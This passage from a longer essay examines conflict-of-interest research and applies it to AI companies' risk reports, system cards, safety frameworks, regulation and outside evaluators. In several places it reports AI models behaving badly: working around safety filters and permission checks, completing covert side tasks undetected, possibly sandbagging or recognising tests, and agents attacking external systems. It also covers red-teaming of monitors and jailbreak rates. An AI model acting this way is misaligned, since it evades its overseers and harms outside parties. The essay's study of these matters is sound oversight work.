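The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that the audience can allow for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this by asking people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from better-informed advisers. The estimators earned more for being accurate. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the estimates were too high (Decision Science News, *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*). The estimators learned of this conflict in only some cases.

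When the conflict was disclosed, estimators still did not discount the advice as much as they should have, and advisers exaggerated more. Cain and colleagues think the advisers did so partly to make up for the discount they expected, and partly because they felt that people who had been warned could look after themselves.

A reader can therefore become more sceptical and still end up further from the truth. In an invented example, a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24, and the estimator takes off $2 and guesses $22. With disclosure, the adviser says $28, and the estimator takes off $5 and guesses $23.

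Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives several reasons why people discount a conflicted adviser's advice too little. One is that they think of conflicts of interest as corruption, so if an adviser seems honest they see nothing to correct. Another is anchoring, in which a number pulls people's estimates towards it even when they know it is irrelevant. In one demonstration, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the total as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after it. Their phone numbers strongly influenced their subsequent guesses of the real date, which was 451.

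A developer's rating could work in the same way. Almost everyone who reads a system card knows that the company sells the model, but a rating of "low" may still influence them. Readers might do better to write down their own estimate before looking at the company's.

Later experiments give conflicting results on whether disclosure makes advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, report further studies in which advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. But Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, list three studies in which disclosure improved the advice. The effect on the audience is also uncertain. Sunita Sah repeated the 2011 research and, according to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found little or no sign that disclosure made people discount the advice more or estimate less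 accurately. She reported that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had found much the same. So there is better evidence that disclosure fails to protect people than that it harms them.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which disclosure helps are often unrealistic, and that it works best when an experiment makes it unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has his own earlier findings to defend, but the argument is consistent with the bias that Moore and colleagues found in people who were trying to be accurate. A disclosure that prompts readers to look for lies won't help much if the assessor believes their own assessment.

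In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy describe a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI companies compete for customers, but a member of the public who dislikes one company's risk assessment can't hire another company to assess the same model. Someone can also check advice about a coin jar at once by counting the coins, whereas a false "low" risk rating might take years to come to light, if it ever did.

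Cain also worries that when a doctor or financial adviser admits to gaining from a recommendation, clients may feel pressure to follow it so as not to seem distrustful or unhelpful. This worry hardly applies to AI, because the pressure depends on a personal relationship, which most readers of a system card don't have with the company that wrote it.

### Doctors reading company-funded trials

Readers can also discount evidence too much, rejecting good studies because of who paid for them. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested for this in 269 American physicians. Each physician read summaries of three invented trials of invented drugs. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as their size and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Each summary gave the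 funder as a large drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, or named no funder. According to NEJM Clinician, the company versions also mentioned the lead author's financial ties, so the experiment tested the effects of company funding and author ties together.

The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones. MDedge reports that they were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after reading about a low-rigour trial than a medium-rigour one. But they were also 32% less likely to prescribe it if the summary said a company had funded the trial than if it named no funder, so disclosing company funding reduced their willingness to prescribe almost as much as a drop from medium to low rigour did. These percentages are reductions in odds, so if half the physicians would have prescribed a drug with no funder named, about 40% would have prescribed it with a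 company named.

Naming a company as the funder lowered physicians' confidence in rigorous trials about as much as in poor ones. Kesselheim and colleagues saw this as a problem, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant" of its credibility. If physicians ignore a large, careful trial because of its sponsor, patients may miss out on a drug that works.

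But the physicians may have been right to mark down the good trials too. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a reader can't see whether a company has held back data, left unfavourable trials unpublished or hired ghostwriters. Discounting company-funded research makes sense if these problems are more common in it, though nobody knows how large the discount should be. Cochrane's finding that standard quality checks miss the industry's bias also supports a discount.

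Whether readers should discount a company's trial less when it is rigorous depends on why they distrust it. Evidence of a good design should mostly remove the worry that the company designed a poor trial, but not the worry that it ran several trials and published the most favorable one. AI developers' risk assessments raise both worries.

The experiment may also have exaggerated how much funding matters to physicians. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the participants knew that the study was about funding disclosure, which would have encouraged them to focus on funding. Two later experiments hid their purpose from participants and found that funding had a much smaller effect.

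Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, from a set of 75 real company-funded trials with favourable results. Some versions named the company, some also gave the authors' ties to it, and some mentioned neither. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' confidence in the conclusions was only 0.4 points lower when the summary gave both than when it gave neither. The researchers had planned the study to detect only large effects, so this difference could easily be due to chance, but the true difference might be as large as 1.3 points.

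In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. Those who read that a drug company had paid for the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.76 among those who saw no funding statement. The disclosure made little difference even though the psychiatrists strongly agreed, with an average of 8 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results.

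The psychiatrists did react to the result itself, rating the trial's credibility at 5.10 if the new drug did no better than an existing one and 4.29 if it did better. They may have distrusted favorable results in general because journals publish too many of them. A reader of AI system cards could likewise demand stronger evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones, whoever reports them.

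The number of summaries each doctor read may also explain some of the disagreement. Kesselheim's physicians each read three, usually with different funders, so the funder stood out, while the French and Dutch doctors each read only one. People also usually read a system card without an independent assessment of the same model beside it, so they may not think about the company's interest even though they know about it.

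### Trying the same methods on AI

None of these experiments tested claims about AI, and readers may not treat an AI company as physicians treat a drug company. Researchers could easily test this directly by writing two versions of a risk assessment, one well argued and one seriously flawed, and randomly attributing each copy to a developer, a university or a government institute. If the developer's name lowered trust in both versions equally, readers would be judging the source separately from the argument. If it lowered trust only in the flawed version, the name would be prompting them to read more carefully. Some participants should read one assessment and others several, since the number read may have affected the results with physicians.

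A regulator could also copy the Gujarat reform by assigning evaluators to AI developers at random, paying the evaluators from a common fund, and having another group repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. This would suit tests with a definite result, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request. It would catch invented or selectively reported scores more easily than reviewers who see only the developer's document.

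But Gujarat's engineers could check each reading against their own measurement of the same pollutant, and the law set a limit. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so nobody could catch an evaluator who sincerely rated it too low. Repeating tests can't reveal a danger that none of them covers. When a developer concludes from its test results that the risk is "low", its judgment is more like valuing E-Settle than measuring smoke, and the agents who valued E-Settle stayed biased even when they were paid for accuracy.

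The drop in emissions would also be hard to copy. Plants had reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly, because the pollution board could fine them or cut off their power. About one plant in ten had lost a utility connection in the year before the experiment. An honest rating of "high" would give an AI developer much less reason to change its model if nothing happened to companies that received one.

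## What AI companies' published risk assessments show and leave out

In Gujarat, the law set the limit on soot emissions and the auditor only had to measure them. An AI developer sets its own limit, designs and carries out the measurement, and decides how to respond to the result. It records these decisions in its safety framework and in the system card for each model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every few months that covers all its models.

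### From a threshold to a release

A developer first sets a threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help a person with something like a science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

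The developer then picks the tests. Anthropic says it uses automated tests, trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, attacks on the model by outside experts, and third-party assessments. It may skip the most laborious tests for a model that does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change its conclusion. When it does, the company is using its existing opinion of the risk to decide how much new evidence to collect.

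Developers also choose how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, a process specialists call elicitation. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so the number of attempts can greatly change a score. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's own tests could not have shown that.

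Developers still face this criticism. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had let the model fail some experiments in ways a competent user would have prevented. In one 24-hour study, the model sat idle for eight hours.

Finally, the developer uses the scores to judge the risk and decides whether to release the model. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), one team at Anthropic tested that model, a second team criticised the results, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer received them. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision.

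| Step | What an outside reader can check |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The wording, and any changes to it |
| Choice of tests | The tests that the developer reports, but not those it left out |
| Elicitation | Very little, unless somebody repeats the test with more effort |
| Interpretation | Whether the conclusion follows from the results, if the developer explains its reasoning |
| Release | The decision and the announced safeguards, but seldom what result would have stopped it |

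### Following the "low" rating

Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Claude Opus 5.5 concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Anthropic carried the rating over from its August *Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that report covers events only up to 15 July, more than two months before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic uses each system card to explain how the new model changes the latest report. But Opus 5.5 matches or beats Anthropic's best earlier models on many tests, so much of the case for its safety comes from evidence about less capable models.

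The most important of the report's eight claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. Anthropic gives four grounds for it: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It considers two of the four strong enough only to make such misalignment "somewhat unlikely", so the claim depends on how strongly the grounds support it together.

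Pieces of evidence that a model is safe add up well only if they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and then sees two pieces of evidence that are each five times as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If the two are independent, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1%. If both depend on the model not having recognised that it was being tested, the second may add almost nothing to the first, and the estimate should stay near 5%. Anthropic lists test recognition among the ways its assessment could be wrong, along with sudden changes in abilities as models grow.

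Anthropic claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have this hidden, widespread misalignment. Its "low" risk rating therefore depends heavily on the model not being misaligned in this way, which is one of the hardest claims for a reader to check.

Some of the published test results reflect badly on the company. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the responses Anthropic monitored. It found no long-term deception, but it reported that the model was among the best it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and a model with that skill would leave less for monitoring to find. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. Most readers could not have learned any of this if Anthropic had not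 disclosed it.

The rating itself is less informative. Anthropic has rated misalignment risk since October 2025, when Bowman and colleagues called it very low but not fully negligible. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 still called the risk very low in February 2026. By May the wording had become "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records. The company thought the risk had risen, but "very low" was broad enough to cover both levels, much as "low" covered most of the scale in the cheap-talk example.

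On 24 July, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" and called Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on its automated alignment tests. Three weeks later, it raised the rating to "low". A reader relying on the improving alignment scores would have expected the rating to stay the same or fall.

Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review the report's honesty, and gave it access to internal documents. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) summarises the result. The model's review described the report as mostly frank, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed and objected to the omission of the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model trained by Anthropic is a strange reviewer of a report on whether such models can be trusted,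 but it had access to internal documents, while Jurkovic and colleagues at METR had only the report. Their terms with Anthropic also let the company veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

A developer can also omit a danger because it doesn't know about it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. iXBT reports that about 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations passed through these platforms. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider them as a source of risk. The company later searched the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious ones. It read 62 of those closely and saw no clear malicious use. It said that discovering the filters were off made other unknown problems more likely. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)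 calls the resulting change to the biological risk assessment a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

Readers of the February report could not have caught this error by checking its reasoning. Anthropic disclosed the error in some detail, which counts in favour of its honesty. But an honest assessment can still be incomplete, so readers should allow for more unpleasant surprises than the February report did.

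### Following the finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity abilities in a coming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach that level.

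OpenAI had published the thresholds in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model can reach the lower level, "High", by developing working zero-day exploits that attackers could use remotely against well-defended systems. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers don't know about. To reach "Critical", a model must either develop such exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

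Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the test's problems or answers during training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

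These results show a great deal about what Astra can do, but they don't quite match the threshold, which requires "many" hardened systems. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not explain how it got from these examples to its conclusion, so readers can't fully retrace this alarming judgement, just as they can't fully retrace reassuring ones. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have decided to err on the side of caution.

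OpenAI's claim about the two new V8 flaws is still easier to check than the "low" rating. OpenAI was reporting the flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they can tell whether the flaws are real. One success proves that a model has an ability, but it can fail many times and still have it, because the developer may not have tried hard enough or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

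*Path to Astra* also claims that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. OpenAI's evidence includes a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had the same independent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra. OpenAI adds filters and monitoring around the model for this reason, but it left the details of how it tested them for a system card to be published at launch.

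OpenAI also recreated the conditions in which its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of. Even zero attempts in 100 independent runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%.

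The finding was a setback for OpenAI. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said the July incident and the first evidence about Astra had made its work on safeguards more urgent. It delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to the strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It said new safety requirements were in place by then, but it had decided for itself when they were good enough.

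### Test scores without reasons

Developers have sometimes published results that seem to conflict with their own conclusions. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them over its High threshold. On one of the four biology tests it reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was close to losing its usefulness. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below the threshold, without explaining why or what score would have changed its conclusion.

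The four scores alone give more reason to think that o3 was dangerous than that it was safe. There may have been a good explanation, since multiple-choice questions and troubleshooting exercises leave out the hands-on laboratory work at which novices often fail. But OpenAI did not make that argument.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages of making weapons. Its evidence was six multiple-choice tests, with no comparison with human experts. Anthropic said that its Sonnet 4 model fell below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. In the earlier system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had warned that one biology test had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. It reported results from the same test for the next generation of models without repeating the warning. Someone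 who read only the newer card would have given the result more weight than Anthropic had thought it deserved.

These examples come from models that are now well behind the frontier, and at least some explanations have improved. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold, and that they limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Biologists can dispute that reasoning, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had said only that the model was below the threshold. But the tests have become worse at ruling out danger. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show how capable they are. Anthropic kept its risk rating for that area at "low", but with less confidence.

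OpenAI gives readers less information than Anthropic does. *GPT 5.5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the model's system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's long ones. A longer card gives critics more chances to find a mistake, though few people read 200 pages and length doesn't necessarily make the argument better.

### Testing with and without the safeguards

A model may be safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge, or because safeguards keep it from sharing the dangerous knowledge it has. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argued that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows how much harm the model could do if somebody stole it or broke its safeguards, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

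Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found that most developers reported safety tests of either the finished model or a version that rarely refuses requests, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but did not report how well the finished models refused. Google reported tests only of the finished Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek published no safety tests of R1.

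They then tried the idea on four models. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. Next they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 70 to 75% of the mild questions correctly and complied with half of the dangerous requests. o1 scored about the same on the mild questions but complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky.

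They acknowledged that their cut-offs for concern, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. Answering an exam question about chemistry also isn't the same as helping someone make a weapon. Still, the study shows that outsiders can find a large difference between two models that would not have shown up in a single kind of test. Anthropic now tests versions with and without safeguards and says which version each result comes from.

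### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public documents and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with Cs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety because the reviewers thought none of their measures would keep a sufficiently capable system under human control.

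Five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral, which did not, told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It said that customers could add the safeguards they needed, and that outside scrutiny was a check on a few companies deciding in private what was safe. Anyone with the weights can repeat a developer's tests, so much less has to be taken on trust, but they can also remove the safeguards, so a good score for the finished model would be less reassuring.

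The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, thought the response rate showed that the companies cared, and said the survey was affecting their internal discussions. The reviewers include prominent researchers who already worry about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Their low grades for existential safety partly reflect a belief that nobody knows how to control such systems, and a reviewer who didn't share it might grade more generously. That belief is less likely to explain the ranking, because the same reviewers graded every company. But grades that depend on public documents partly measure how much a company publishes, and a company that publishes a lot can still be wrong.

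### Rules that changed under competition

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts".

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

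Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. It also said that no company could easily meet some of the old policy's later requirements alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. This reasoning is close to the reason Shane Legg gave in 2008 for building AGI, and it may be correct. But a pause harms a company least when it is far ahead, and the new policy keeps the promise to pause only in that situation, with Anthropic itself judging how large its lead is. The promise no longer applies when competitors put the most pressure on the company's judgement.

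Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He thought its most important parts were the regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and the requirement that senior officials and the board give approval before big advances in capability. The public therefore gets more information from Anthropic than before, but fewer promises. A reader could reasonably keep believing the company's reported test results while giving much less weight to its statements about what it will do later.

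Anthropic also revised its threshold definitions for AI research and for new biological weapons between its February and August reports. iXBT reports that the biological threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and now covers only those that can replace scarce human expertise. A model that gave a skilled team substantial help without replacing its experts would no longer cross the threshold.

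NASA's officials also found reasons to redefine failure as their shuttles' O-rings wore away. A developer may have better reasons for changing a threshold, since the first version can easily be vague or aimed at the wrong thing. Readers can check whether a model was close to the old threshold when the company changed it, and whether the company reports how the model would have done under the old wording.

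Some frameworks go further and let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that the danger already exists, so one more risky model adds little. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, accepts that it makes sense to ask how much a model adds to existing risk, but finds several problems with using rivals as the baseline. One is that a developer can't easily measure what a rival's model can do or how well its safeguards work, so it may wrongly conclude that lowering its own safeguards is harmless.

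Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and gives one in a million of them seriously harmful medical advice each year. If the company weakens its safeguards because a rival has, and the rate rises to three in a million, the number of people harmed each year rises from 100 to 300. GovAI also worries that one careless company could set off a sudden drop in safeguards across the industry, or that many small reductions, each acceptable compared with the last, could add up to a large one.

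Companies sometimes hold back a model. In its August report, Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than its best public model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has no plans to release it but isn't slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic might be withholding the model for safety, or because it was built for specialised internal work. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if caution meant giving up an important product.

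### What developers must publish

Until recently, companies published all this by choice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much third-party evaluators were involved.

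SB 53 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and the European rules, so it is unclear whether SB 53 requires the company to keep a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. The ban should discourage companies from inventing test results, but it does little to prevent motivated reasoning, because a developer that persuades itself that the risk is low is acting in good faith.

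Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to check reasoning that the public never sees.

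Both sets of rules let companies withhold sensitive material. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text that could help people misuse a model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. The company showed the full text to an internal team whose job is to find weaknesses and to its technical staff more widely, and promised to show it to some outside reviewers. It asks all of these reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate.

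Developers have good reason to withhold some material. A precise account of how a model got past the hardest step in making a pathogen would help someone who wanted to make one. Developers also have to keep some test questions private, because future models might otherwise learn the answers. OpenAI feared this had happened with ExploitBench. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, because the company that stands to lose money decides whether the public benefit is large enough to justify publication.

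These reasons don't apply to much of what the documents omit. A developer could state how many tests it ran, how many attempts it gave the model and what score would have stopped the release, and none of this would help anyone build a weapon. SB 53 already requires companies to describe and justify their redactions, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. If a passage is too dangerous to publish, the public can still benefit if someone outside the company can read it.

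## Outside reviews of AI companies, and who pays for them

The public can't read the redacted parts of a risk report, but some outsiders can. If an outsider and a developer assess the same system, readers can compare their conclusions and see whether the developer's looks too favourable.

### Comparing the assessments

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, by Bowman and colleagues. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it doubted some of the report's arguments and evidence. Anthropic had gathered most of the evidence itself, so METR's agreement supports the report's reasoning more than its facts.

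In March 2026 METR checked some of the facts for itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

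Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk depend partly on this kind of monitoring, because close monitoring gives the company a better chance of stopping a misaligned model. In three weeks, one outsider found flaws in the monitoring that Anthropic's own staff had missed. This doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, since Anthropic had other grounds for them and could fix the flaws.

Two separate reviews would give some idea of how many flaws remain, which a single review can't show. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one reviewer finds six flaws and another finds five, with two flaws on both lists. The second reviewer found a third of the first reviewer's flaws, so the five are probably about a third of all the flaws, which makes 15 in total. The reviewers have found nine of them, so about six remain. If both reviewers tend to notice the same easy flaws, the true number is higher.

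Outside reviewers don't always reach a conclusion. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and would not call any of them robust. METR had no product whose release depended on the result, which may have made the uncertainty easier to admit. Outside reviews can also cause alarm. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that people in the field were worried by a METR report that November on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. They feared that the leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

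These cases are too few, and the access too uneven, to measure how far developers' risk assessments lean towards reassurance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the same limits on METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When one of these groups finds nothing alarming, readers can't easily tell whether there was no problem or the review was too limited to find one.

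The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. Its members benefit from this view, but Apollo Research, which would benefit from the opposite view, also says that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. Apollo thinks outsiders can contribute specialised skill in detecting scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and can spread the cost of that skill over several developers.

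Evaluators also make mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, ran a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose name happened to match the exercise's fictional target. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced several customers' incidents to the same fault. If two developers get good results from the same evaluator, a single mistake could therefore explain both.

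### How companies respond to outside findings

An outsider's finding makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for signs that companies act on such findings. They collected 449 reports on frontier models published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 separate findings in these reports, 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, by the standards in developers' own safety frameworks.

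The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings that had no recorded response. The study counted a response only if the company had described it publicly and said which finding prompted it, so a company that fixed a flaw quietly looked the same as one that did nothing. If companies quietly fixed half of these 154 findings, they left 77 significant findings (43% of the total) without a fix. The study can't show whether the real figure is higher or lower. Customers and regulators also have trouble telling a quiet fix from no fix. A developer could remove the doubt by listing the outside findings about each model and saying what it changed, or why it changed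 nothing.

The Belfer researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and that only one of these cases involved binding action.

### How evaluators depend on developers

Gabriel Alfour's essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that the whole system of outside evaluation is unsound. According to a summary by the Torchbearer Community, which Alfour co-founded, he objects that evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of their confidentiality agreements, and that evaluators and companies share people and a culture.

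One commenter on the essay thought it was unfair to criticize people for moving between AI developers and evaluators. The commenter argued that few people understand these systems, so some of them will inevitably make that move, just as financial experts move between Wall Street and its regulators. The commenter wanted critics to point to bad decisions instead of past employers.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, which presumably helps METR know where to look. A future job is more worrying than a past one, because an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to avoid annoying it, and nobody can detect that hope from a published report.

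The same commenter found Alfour more convincing on the claim that evaluators fear losing access to models if they speak out. This fear can affect what evaluators say even if no developer threatens them, because their staff know they would have little left to evaluate without access to the next model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. It distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources the test needs, such as computers, money and access to models. Groups that controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. The African projects mostly concerned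 local languages and uses of AI, not developers' risk ratings, but METR is in a similar position when it can design any test it likes but needs a developer's permission to run it on an unreleased model.

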